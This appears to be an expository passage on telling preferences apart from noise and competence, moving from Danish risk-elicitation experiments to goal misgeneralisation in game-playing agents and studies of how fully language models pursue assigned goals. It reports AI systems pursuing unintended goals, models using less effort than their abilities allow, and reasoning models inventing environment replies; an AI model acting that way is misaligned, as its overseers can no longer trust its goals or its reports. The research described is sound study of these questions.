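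Much of this bias comes from rows where people with either candidate preference would choose the same lottery. For an experimenter comparing γ = 0 with γ = 0.5, only rows 3 to 5 of list 1 are opposed tests. On the other seven rows, both kinds of people prefer the safe lottery twice and the risky one five times. Random picks on those seven rows therefore add more safe choices than they remove, and anyone who only counts safe choices will mistake the extra ones for caution. On list 2 the imbalance is reversed, since both kinds of people prefer the safe lottery on five such rows and the risky one on two.

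### The Danish experiment

Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults aged 18 to 80 to take part online. About 11% did, and 2,334 people completed the first experiment, which used list 1, in May 2008. About a year later, 1,396 of them completed the second, which used list 2. Andersson and colleagues paid each participant for one randomly selected row. They measured cognitive ability with 20 pattern puzzles. Participants had ten minutes and solved about nine puzzles on average.

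The correlation changed sign, as predicted. The 2013 working-paper version reports −0.073 on list 1 and +0.114 on list 2, both clearly different from zero, after excluding people who chose the same side on every row. Among the 905 people who took both tests and switched at least once in each, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084. Since the people and the ability scores were the same, Andersson and colleagues concluded that the correlation was spurious and that ability is related to random decision making, not to risk preference.

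These correlations are weak. On list 1, a person one standard deviation above average in ability made about 0.14 fewer safe choices, and ability alone explained 0.5% of the variation. But a small difference in error rates is enough to produce an effect this size. For someone with γ = 0.25, changing e by seven percentage points changes the number of safe choices by 0.14. Their later estimates from both lists together imply that e differs by about six points per standard deviation of ability.

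Besides random error, a habit of switching near the middle of the list could explain the reversal. Earlier experiments with skewed lists suggested that some people do this whatever list they see. If people with lower ability do it more often, they would produce the same two correlations without choosing at random. Under either explanation, the correlations would reflect how people handle the test and not how much they dislike risk.

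### Noise models that put people in the wrong order

Estimating preferences and errors together requires a model of how errors arise. The standard approach applies a rule such as the Boltzmann rule to the difference in expected utility between the two lotteries. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that this approach can go wrong even with the correct utility function. The standard models can sharply violate *monotonicity*, the natural requirement that a more risk-averse person be more likely to choose the safe lottery.

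Row 3 of list 1 gives an example. With β = 1 and amounts in crowns, the Boltzmann rule predicts the following choices.

| γ | Chance of choosing the safe lottery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 52% |

The person with γ = 2 dislikes risk far more than the person with γ = 0.5 but takes the risky lottery much more often. A high γ makes the utility function almost flat over these prizes, so the difference in expected utility nearly disappears. Because rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing β, raising γ here also makes the person choose more randomly. An observed rate of 66% fits both γ = 1 and γ ≈ 0.19, so an analyst cannot determine from this row which is right, even if β is known. Apesteguia and Ballester warn that such models can make preferences impossible to identify and can bias estimates.

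The alternative is to put the noise into γ itself. In these *random parameter models*, a person's γ varies a little from choice to choice, and the person takes the safe lottery whenever γ is above the value at which the two lotteries are equally good, which is about 0.13 for row 3. People with a higher average γ are then always more likely to choose the safe lottery. This still holds if some choices are purely random, as long as not all of them are.

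### Using both lists and letting noise vary

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, applied a random parameter model to the 1,396 people who completed both lists. They first assumed the same amount of noise for everyone, then let it vary with ability, age, sex, education and personality. The table shows the estimated change in γ for each additional puzzle solved, with standard errors in parentheses.

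| Data | Same noise for everyone | Noise varies between people |
|---|---|---|
| List 1 | −0.0148 (0.0046) | −0.0130 (0.0042) |
| List 2 | 0.0011 (0.0033) | 0.0016 (0.0035) |
| Both lists | −0.0088 (0.0047) | −0.0065 (0.0043) |

Combining the lists reduced the apparent effect of ability but did not remove it. Letting noise vary as well made the effect statistically insignificant, and Andersson and colleagues conclude that an experimenter needs both remedies. With list 1 alone, the effect stayed large and significant even when noise could vary. One possible reason is that a person who always switches near the middle shows no inconsistency within a single list, so the model fits the habit as a preference.

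The evidence that ability has no effect on risk preference is weaker than the change in significance suggests. Using both lists reduced the estimate by only about a quarter, and the earlier estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The final estimate is compatible with γ falling by about 0.05 for each standard deviation increase in ability, and the average γ is about 0.25. The evidence that ability is related to random picks is much stronger, with an estimate more than six times its standard error.

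Noise can also hide a real relation. Older participants made more random choices, and allowing for this in the model made it somewhat clearer that they were less averse to risk. The results for personality hardly changed. For example, more agreeable people were more averse to risk under either assumption about noise.

### Replies and later evidence

Bruner argued in 2017 that more risk-averse people make fewer errors. He estimated each person's risk aversion, then compared it with how often the person chose an option that was worse whatever happened. Andersson and colleagues replied that errors had biased his estimates of risk aversion. On Bruner's task, a risk-averse person who makes more errors looks even more risk-averse, so the relation he found may not show that risk aversion reduces errors.

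Other researchers have asked whether the problem extends beyond the Danish sample. Amador, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2019) studied this with 556 participants in *Consistent and inconsistent choices under uncertainty*, and a later version of their work is subtitled "Errors, not preferences". Vieider re-examined experiments from Afghanistan in which exposure to violence seemed to strengthen people's preference for certainty, and attributed that result to differences in noise too.

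*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The average correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.02. The paper also grouped the tests of risk aversion by how risk-averse a person choosing at random would appear compared with a risk-neutral person.

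| A random chooser looks | Correlations | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 36 | −0.10 |
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 0.02 |
| Risk-seeking | 14 | 0.01 |

The negative correlation appears where the error explanation predicts it, but the explanation also predicts a positive correlation in the last group, where there is hardly any. The grouping is also not entirely reliable. On Dohmen and colleagues' list, people choose 20 times between a coin toss for $300 or nothing and a sure amount, which rises from $0 to $190 in steps of $10. A risk-neutral person prefers the coin toss on the first 15 rows, while a random chooser takes it on about ten of the 20. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues explain that random choice therefore looks risk-averse on this list, yet they class the list as one where random choice looks risk-seeking.

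An earlier meta-analysis by Lilleholt, *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, found a weak negative relation between ability and risk aversion for gambles with only gains and none for gambles with losses. It covered a wider range of tasks, including some in which people learn the odds from experience. Neither review supports a strong general link, but a weak one remains possible.

### Balancing the lists

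Experiments should include some tests on which noise raises measured risk aversion and others on which noise lowers it, and the analysis should let noise vary with ability. On the Danish lists, the two effects happen to cancel for a typical participant. Someone with γ = 0.25 is expected to make 3 + 2e safe choices on list 1 and 7 − 2e on list 2, for a total of 10 whatever e is.

This resembles worst-case design because it needs no prior on the error rate. But it depends on a nominal value for γ, the quantity the experimenter wants to measure. The total is 7 + 3e at γ = 0 and 13 − 3e at γ = 0.5, so errors still make a person with γ = 0 look more cautious and a person with γ = 0.5 look less cautious. Andersson and colleagues likewise say that full balance is hard to achieve without knowing people's preferences in advance.

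The cancellation also requires the same error rate on both lists. When Andersson and colleagues estimated the lists separately, assuming the same noise for everyone, the results implied that participants picked at random on about 31% of rows on list 1 and 61% on list 2.

Balance also does not ensure that the tests are informative, whereas a standardised maximin design tries to. Across the two lists, a person who chooses at random makes ten safe choices on average, the same as someone with γ = 0.25. We can tell them apart by the pattern of their choices rather than the total, because only the random chooser keeps switching back and forth.

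The second half of the lesson is to estimate the nuisance parameter. Rows on which everyone should prefer the same lottery show how often people err, much as the shared test shows how carefully the commuter chooses. An experimenter using a compound design would choose rows partly for this purpose, whereas the Danish experiment used two fixed lists. Its analysis estimated how noise varies with traits such as ability and age, rather than a separate error rate for each person. Andersson and colleagues consider separate estimates promising but note that these require many more choices per person.

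Estimating noise matters more here than it did for the commuter, whose opposed test favours the right goal at any β above zero. Risk aversion can take any value, and even a small error rate on a price list can shift the estimate. If the error rate differs between groups, they will seem to differ in risk preference unless the design or analysis corrects for it.

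## A game-playing agent that ignores the coin

Careless people look cautious on some price lists, and trained AI systems can mislead an observer in a similar way. The best-known case is a video game character that runs past a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle or a monster kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward.

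In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to a random place the character could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

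Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels largely stopped the agents from skipping it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level later collected coins wherever they were.

Counting collected coins is a poor measure of the agent's goal, because a character heading for the end often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a character that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. So more than half of the levels were close to shared tests, on which an agent gets the coin whichever goal it has. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's extra 3.6 percentage points may simply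 reflect its skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, how often a character would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline implied, even when every training coin had been at the end, so the coin may have attracted the agents slightly.

### What could explain the missed coins

The agent's goal may be to reach the end of the level. Its goal may instead be to get the coin, but it may fail to recognise the coin away from its usual place, or recognise it but be unable to plan a detour. The last two are failures of competence, and an observer could mistake either for a different goal.

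The published results rule out general incompetence, since an incompetent agent would not reach the end of the level so reliably. They are less clear about whether the agent could make a detour to get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Lack of foresight is not a very natural explanation, because by then the agent had nothing left to do except go back. But this is one level, and in training the coin was never to the left of the character, so the agent may never have learned to turn round.

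*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) refers to a test in which the agent kept going to the end even when the coin was directly in front of it, but Langosco and colleagues describe only random coin placements. Putting the coin on the agent's path would also prove little, because the agent would collect it just by running to the end.

The success of the 2% training mixture doesn't settle the question either. It shows that the same kind of network can learn to fetch coins from random places, but the extra levels could have taught the agent to want the coin, to recognise it against a new background, or to turn round for it. Any of these changes would improve the score.

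The best evidence about whether the agent could recognise the coin comes from its *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, a method that pairs the critic with an *actor* that chooses the moves. In a comparison of 950 images with and without a coin, the critic's estimate rose towards the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference anywhere. If the critic had learned to value the coin and could recognise it only in its usual place, the coin should have changed the estimate there.

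The actor, though, seems to have learned to move right, not to reach the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Even "the end of the level" therefore covered two goals that could not be told apart in the training levels.

### When failing to recognise something counts as a different goal

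Langosco and colleagues write in their introduction that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, and they call this goal misgeneralisation. In slides for a talk on the paper, they give a change of contrast that corrupts the agent's observations as an example of failed capability. Both agents go wrong because of what they see, so the boundary between goal misgeneralisation and failed capability depends partly on how the experimenter describes the goal.

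In another of their experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that when agents in this test seemed to prefer shape, it was because of the colour channel they happened to use to detect the goal. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent trained on yellow lines can find them by detecting only one of those colours. An agent that detects red may then go to the red line regardless of its shape.

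*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about planning. Judging whether a target is within reach takes skill, and an agent that misjudges this may pick the wrong target.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that compares how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing one of many possible goals and if it were a "device" that follows fixed rules. They average over the agent's error rate with a uniform prior, much as a Bayesian experimenter averages over β. On scripted paths through a grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 0.07 for mostly random wandering. The test separates goal-directed paths from aimless ones, but it would not detect a coin-seeker that can't plan detours, because its model of the agent allows for random slips but not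 for limited foresight.

### An illustrative test with three kinds of level

An experimenter could tell some of these explanations apart by choosing where to put the coin. The percentages below, invented for illustration, are the chances that the agent collects the coin.

| Position of the coin | Wants the end | Wants the coin, recognises it only at the end | Wants the coin, cannot plan detours | Wants the coin, fully able |
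|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end (shared) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One step off the route (opposed, easy) | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Behind a long detour (opposed, hard) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 70% |

The 20% and 2% are accident rates. The experimenter can measure them by making the coin invisible, without assuming anything about the agent's skill.

Suppose the agent wants the coin, and the experimenter knows that it can recognise the coin but not whether it can plan a detour. If the agent can plan one, a detour level gives 2.13 nats of evidence against the goal of reaching the end, compared with 0.83 for a level with the coin one step off the route. If it can't, the detour level gives no evidence. The four approaches favour these designs.

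| How the experimenter chooses | At the end | One step off | Behind a detour | Trials for 5 nats, fully able | Trials for 5 nats, no detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent can plan detours | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | No number is enough |
| Maximise the average score, if the chance that it can is above 39% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | No number is enough |
| Maximise the lowest efficiency | 0% | 62% | 38% | 4 | 10 |
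| Compound design, κ = 0.5 | 17% | 23% | 60% | 3 | 26 |

The compound design also estimates the agent's success rate on each kind of level, so it is the only design that uses levels with the coin at the end. Like the local design, it assumes that the agent can plan detours and therefore uses most of its trials to test detours.

The last column also applies to an agent that wants the end. This agent ignores coins behind detours, but so does a coin-seeker that can't plan, so only ignoring coins one step off the route is evidence against the coin goal. An experimenter who ran only detour levels and assumed the agent could plan would get about 1.1 nats per trial in favour of the end, whichever of these two agents was playing.

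None of the designs can distinguish an agent that wants to reach the end of the level from one that wants the coin but recognises it only at the end, because the two behave identically on all three kinds of level. Distinguishing them requires a level where the coin is in its usual surroundings but the route continues to the right. The permeable-wall design could be adapted by putting the coin beside the wall, just out of the character's path. A coin-seeker that recognises the coin there would stop for it, while an agent that wants to move right would keep running.

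### Cheap trials and readable probabilities

The trial numbers in the table are tiny for a game that generates a new level from any random seed, so the difference between 4 trials and 26 hardly matters with artificial agents. Armstrong and colleagues' 50,000 test levels would be enough for any of these designs if some of the coins were one step off the route.

The experimenter can also run the same level twice, once with the coin visible and once without. Unlike a dog or a person, the agent won't remember the first run unless its designers gave it a memory.

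An experimenter can often read the agent's choice probabilities directly, too. The actor gives each possible move a number called a *logit*. The program turns logits into probabilities by the Boltzmann rule, with the logits in place of values and a *sampling temperature* in place of 1/β. Because logits need not equal values, a sampling temperature of 1 does not by itself mean that β is 1.

Reading the logits as values would be a mistake, because they need not be values. PPO makes a move more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted, but it doesn't require the difference between two logits to match the difference in reward. On flat ground, walking right and jumping right may lead to the same coin equally well, yet training can leave one of them far more likely. An observer who read the logits as values would then conclude that the agent likes jumping. Choice and value also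 differed in the case of the permeable wall, where the actor ran past the place where its critic predicted the most reward.

Even if the logits were proportional to values, the experimenter could learn only the product of β and the difference in value from them, and changing the sampling temperature would not separate the two. An agent that turns towards the coin 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so 16% of the time at 0.5 and 40% of the time at 2, but the experimenter could have calculated both figures from the original logits. Lowering the temperature, like raising β, doesn't help the agent recognise a coin or plan a detour.

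### Newer experiments on goals and capabilities

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many informative training levels an agent needs. In one of their games, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A level is "distinguishing" if an agent that is perfect at reaching the corner could do badly at getting the cheese, so such a level is close to an opposed test. They varied the share of these levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

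With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests, and about 1% in a third game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training may not correct this behavior when distinguishing levels are rare. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops within 0.01 of the best average reward, an agent can ignore the cheese entirely when no more than 1% of levels are distinguishing.

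Their remedy is to let an adversary pick the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the cheese maze, this prevented the problem even when only 1% of levels in the underlying mixture were distinguishing ones. It worked less well in the keys and chests game when the adversary had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's past results, because high scores were rare and so the estimates were biased.

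To check that the agents weren't failing for lack of capability, Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that ordinarily trained agents scored well on non-distinguishing levels, and that on distinguishing levels they scored well by the standard of the wrong goal. The second check is more useful because it shows that the mouse could find its way in the same mazes in which it missed the cheese. It doesn't show that the mouse could recognise the cheese, or that the cheese was as easy to reach as the corner. They came closer to the three-level plan by making 122 versions of one maze, with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different positions. As the share of distinguishing levels in training rose, the mouse succeeded with the cheese in more positions. Mapping success by cheese position could reveal an agent that fails only where the cheese requires a detour.

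Brown and Young (2026) measured preferences on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object, if either, it reached within 200 steps.

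Recording "neither" separately keeps some failures from counting as choices. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted choices with the Boltzmann rule. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between most of these objects.

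Competence still affects the scores, because Brown and Young treat "neither" as an option with its own value. An agent that looks for an object and gets lost will seem to value that object less. They also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. The model's error, measured by KL divergence, was 58% lower than that of random guessing when "neither" counted as an outcome, but only 47% lower when they excluded it. So part of the model's success comes from predicting how often agents reach either object.

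Brown and Young interpret one of the model's settings as how effectively agents pursue their training goals. Its fitted value of 0.698 implies that a fully trained agent finds its target about 81% of the time when nothing else is in the maze. They fitted this value to all 298 agents together, so the model cannot show whether a particular agent passes an object because it doesn't want the object or because it navigates badly.

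*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes the distinction in a formal definition, under which an agent's goal has misgeneralised only if the agent remains robustly capable in the new situations. The CoinRun agent meets this condition for running to the end, but nobody has yet shown that it could have fetched the coin if that had been its goal.

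## Measuring goal pursuit apart from ability

When a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be trying, and the same question was left open about the CoinRun agent. Researchers have dealt with this in two main ways. They either fit a β to the agent's behaviour and ask how well the goal then explains it, or measure the agent's abilities on separate tasks and compare its performance with what those abilities allow.

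### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) fit β in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The goal hypothesis assigns a utility of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better this goal predicts the mouse's moves than random guessing does. The predictions are as random as possible for a given average utility, which for a single choice gives the Boltzmann rule.

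The two moves differ by 2 units and the log-odds of an 80% choice are ln 4, so the best β is (ln 4)/2 = ln 2, or about 0.69. The prediction then matches the mouse exactly, and its average log probability is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an infinite β and scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two moves. The scores measure the evidence per choice, in nats, that the mouse is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random. Gathering 5 nats of evidence from the 80% mouse takes about 26 choices.

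Fitting β makes the score independent of the reward's scale, because doubling the utilities halves the best β. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would lower the 80% mouse's score from 0.17 to −0.13, even though the mouse and its goal stayed the same.

The fitted β can also be negative, so a goal and its opposite get the same score. If we suppose the mouse wants to avoid the cheese, β = −ln 2 predicts the same moves and again gives 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident, and results far below chance are as unlikely as results far above it. They mention a simple fix: make the score negative if the agent does worse than random.

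An experimenter comparing two rival goals needs either this fix or a second test. In the commuter's opposed test, the goals are exact opposites, so both score 0.030. On the 66/34 mixture of opposed and shared trials, saving money scores 0.058 and saving time scores 0.006. The difference, 0.052, is the KL form of the T-criterion, so the design that maximises that criterion also maximises the difference between the scores.

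### What a low score can mean

The 80% mouse scores 0.19 whether it is careless, has a poor sense of smell or doesn't care much about cheese. MacDermott and colleagues computed scores for an agent in a windy gridworld with a cliff. They varied how often the agent moved randomly, from 10% to 90% of the time, and had it otherwise take the best move for its goal. The score fell towards 0 as the agent moved randomly more often, even though its goal stayed the same.

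The score also fell when MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four, even though the agent always made the best move. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when many ways of behaving would succeed. The researchers therefore describe the score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal pursuit.

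Fitting β doesn't correct for limited foresight either. The prize-seeker that looks one step ahead takes the coin on 73% of far trials. Even with the sign added, its score is 0.11 for the coin goal and −0.11 for the prize goal.

To learn why the mouse scores only 0.19, an experimenter would have to test its sense of smell separately. If the mouse can identify the correct side only 80% of the time, it is doing as well as it can. If it can always identify the correct side, it achieves only 60% of the improvement over random choice that its sense of smell makes possible.

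### Building towers from blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this comparison for language models. They define goal-directedness as

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choice, and R* is what the model would achieve by making full use of its abilities. If random towers average 15 cm, full ability would give 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than random, and 1 means that it does everything it can, even if the result is poor. The formula measures how fully a model pursues a goal it has been given, not which of several goals it has.

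The tasks use three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
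| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers move by move | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure, plan and build | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, a random action replaces the model's move 20% of the time, and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears 20% of the time.

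To estimate R* for information gathering, Everitt and colleagues first measure the model's errors when it estimates the height of a single block. A simulation then takes the true heights from one of the model's tower-building runs, adds a randomly chosen measured error to each, and builds a tower from the two blocks that seem tallest. R* is the average true height of these towers over 10,000 repetitions. For the planning tasks, the simulation considers only as many arrangements as the model managed to list, and adds the model's typical errors in evaluating and selecting them.

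The study tested three Gemini models, three GPT models and two Claude models in March and April 2025. Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask for each number of blocks. The study left out runs that took too many steps, which came mainly from smaller models. It also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies.

Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to use slightly less than their full ability on the two tasks that required measuring, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

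The scores for goal pursuit differed from performance on the task. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built as well as they had in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect in that test but no better than the other models at the whole task.

Everitt and colleagues also tried prompts meant to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked at gathering information. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. They report that even the encouraged model performed far below what its abilities allowed. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the same model got nearly a full score on the same task.

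### Subtasks as tests of competence

The subtasks serve much the same purpose as the commuter's shared test. They measure how well the model can do each part, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess its competence when interpreting the whole task. The whole task resembles an opposed test, with building well on one side and finishing quickly on the other. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which could conflict with taking many measurements.

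Ability has to make a large difference on the whole task. An error of 0.1 cm in the average height of the model's towers changes the score by 0.05 if full ability adds 2 cm to a random tower, but by 0.5 if it adds only 0.2 cm. Several models had full scores for cognitive effort but lower scores on other tasks, so a full score on one task doesn't show that a model always tries its hardest.

A score above 1 suggests that the experimenter has underestimated the model's competence, because no agent can do better than its full ability allows. Chance can also push a score slightly above 1. An overestimate is harder to detect because it produces a score below 1, which looks like a lack of effort.

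### When skill or effort changes between tasks

The scores depend on the assumptions that skill on the subtasks carries over to the whole task and that the model tries its hardest on the subtasks. If reduced effort and lost skill each lower the improvement over random choice proportionally, the score is the share of skill that carries over, times the effort on the whole task, divided by the effort on the subtasks. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

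| Skill that carries over | Effort on the subtasks | Effort on the whole task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |

The first two models get the same score, although the second uses all its ability and fails only because it can't combine the parts. The third gets a full score even though it performs at half its ability on everything, and only the fourth triggers the warning.

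Everitt and colleagues checked the first assumption in two ways. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea about how to combine the subtasks, although on three of the four tasks all the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task on their own, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall. But because the experimenter supplied the plan, this test doesn't rule out poor planning as a cause.

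Encouraging prompts don't make a model better at arithmetic, so if they lead to taller towers, at least some of the model's shortfall without them was probably due to a lack of effort.

The second assumption is weaker. Everitt and colleagues argue that small subtasks need less motivation than long tasks, which is plausible, but a model could still hold back on them. They themselves use the number of readings in the height-estimation subtask as another measure of goal-directedness, and it ranks the models in much the same order as the main scores. If models that try less also take fewer readings, the subtask underestimates their ability and the formula overestimates their effort. The real differences between models would then be larger than the differences in their scores.

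An experimenter could avoid some of this by giving the model ten readings of a block and asking for an estimate. This would test whether the model can combine readings, regardless of whether it would have asked for them. For an 8 cm block, the average of ten readings has a standard error of about 0.25 cm, compared with 0.8 cm for a single reading.

### Is goal pursuit a property of the agent?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well an observer's formal model fits the agent.

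Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern goals that the agent can't affect. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering at random behave alike. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is 0 in such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every possible behaviour then gets the same score. They grant that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle such cases, because it accounts for what the agent can do. But without cheese, an agent with full ability does no better than one choosing at random, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. The test is then uninformative, and an experimenter can fix it by putting cheese in the grid.

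The objection that goals can always be described more finely is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, to eat now or later, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals with an opposed test. For instance, swapping the cheese for another food separates wanting cheese from wanting to stop being hungry. But no finite set of tests covers every possible refinement. In CoinRun, "the end of the level" turned out to cover two finer goals, reaching the wall and moving right.

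Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these models assume a single agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on anyone else's. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A model in which each mouse reasons about the other quickly becomes too large to compute.

They don't expect an agent's internals to reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, the classifiers may have been unsuitable. They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations with other agents, but they are open to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, with the assumptions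 stated openly.

### Checking an agent's moves against its beliefs

One response to these problems is to combine behaviour with evidence about what the agent believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls, as an agent with limited skill would.

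They then rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which left the difficulty unchanged. The model did about equally well, so it had no detectable preference for particular directions or places. In other grids they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key was on one of them, the model took that path in 67% of runs. This test is well designed because a lack of foresight can't explain a preference between equally short paths. But the 67% needs to be compared with how often the model takes the same path when the key isn't there.

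To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many failures came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal pursuit.

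Some of this agreement may be coincidence. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong map will make many bad moves look right. The agreement was 88% in the most open grids that produced any mistakes, but only 37% in mazes, where usually just one move is right. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the reconstructed map. Changing the internal activity at a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so the experiments don't show that it uses the decoded information.

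### Consistent and random errors

Repeated runs show whether an agent makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error. A high share can be interpreted as a sign that the model is failing haphazardly rather than consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

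Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The random share of errors was higher on questions that required longer reasoning. It was also higher in the longer half of the answers to the same science question, although accuracy was similar in both halves. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They infer that future AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They did the research in summer 2025, so it doesn't cover models released since.

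Splitting error into bias and variance doesn't separate wrong goals from lack of skill. A person who wants to cross a river but can't swim ends up on the near bank every time, so their error is all bias even though their goal is right. A system might instead pursue its own goal on 30% of trials and the intended goal on the rest, with perfect skill at both. If we score the intended result as 1 and anything else as 0, the mean squared error is 0.30, of which 0.09 is squared bias and 0.21 is variance. So 70% of the error is classed as random, even though the system was pursuing its own goal every time it failed.

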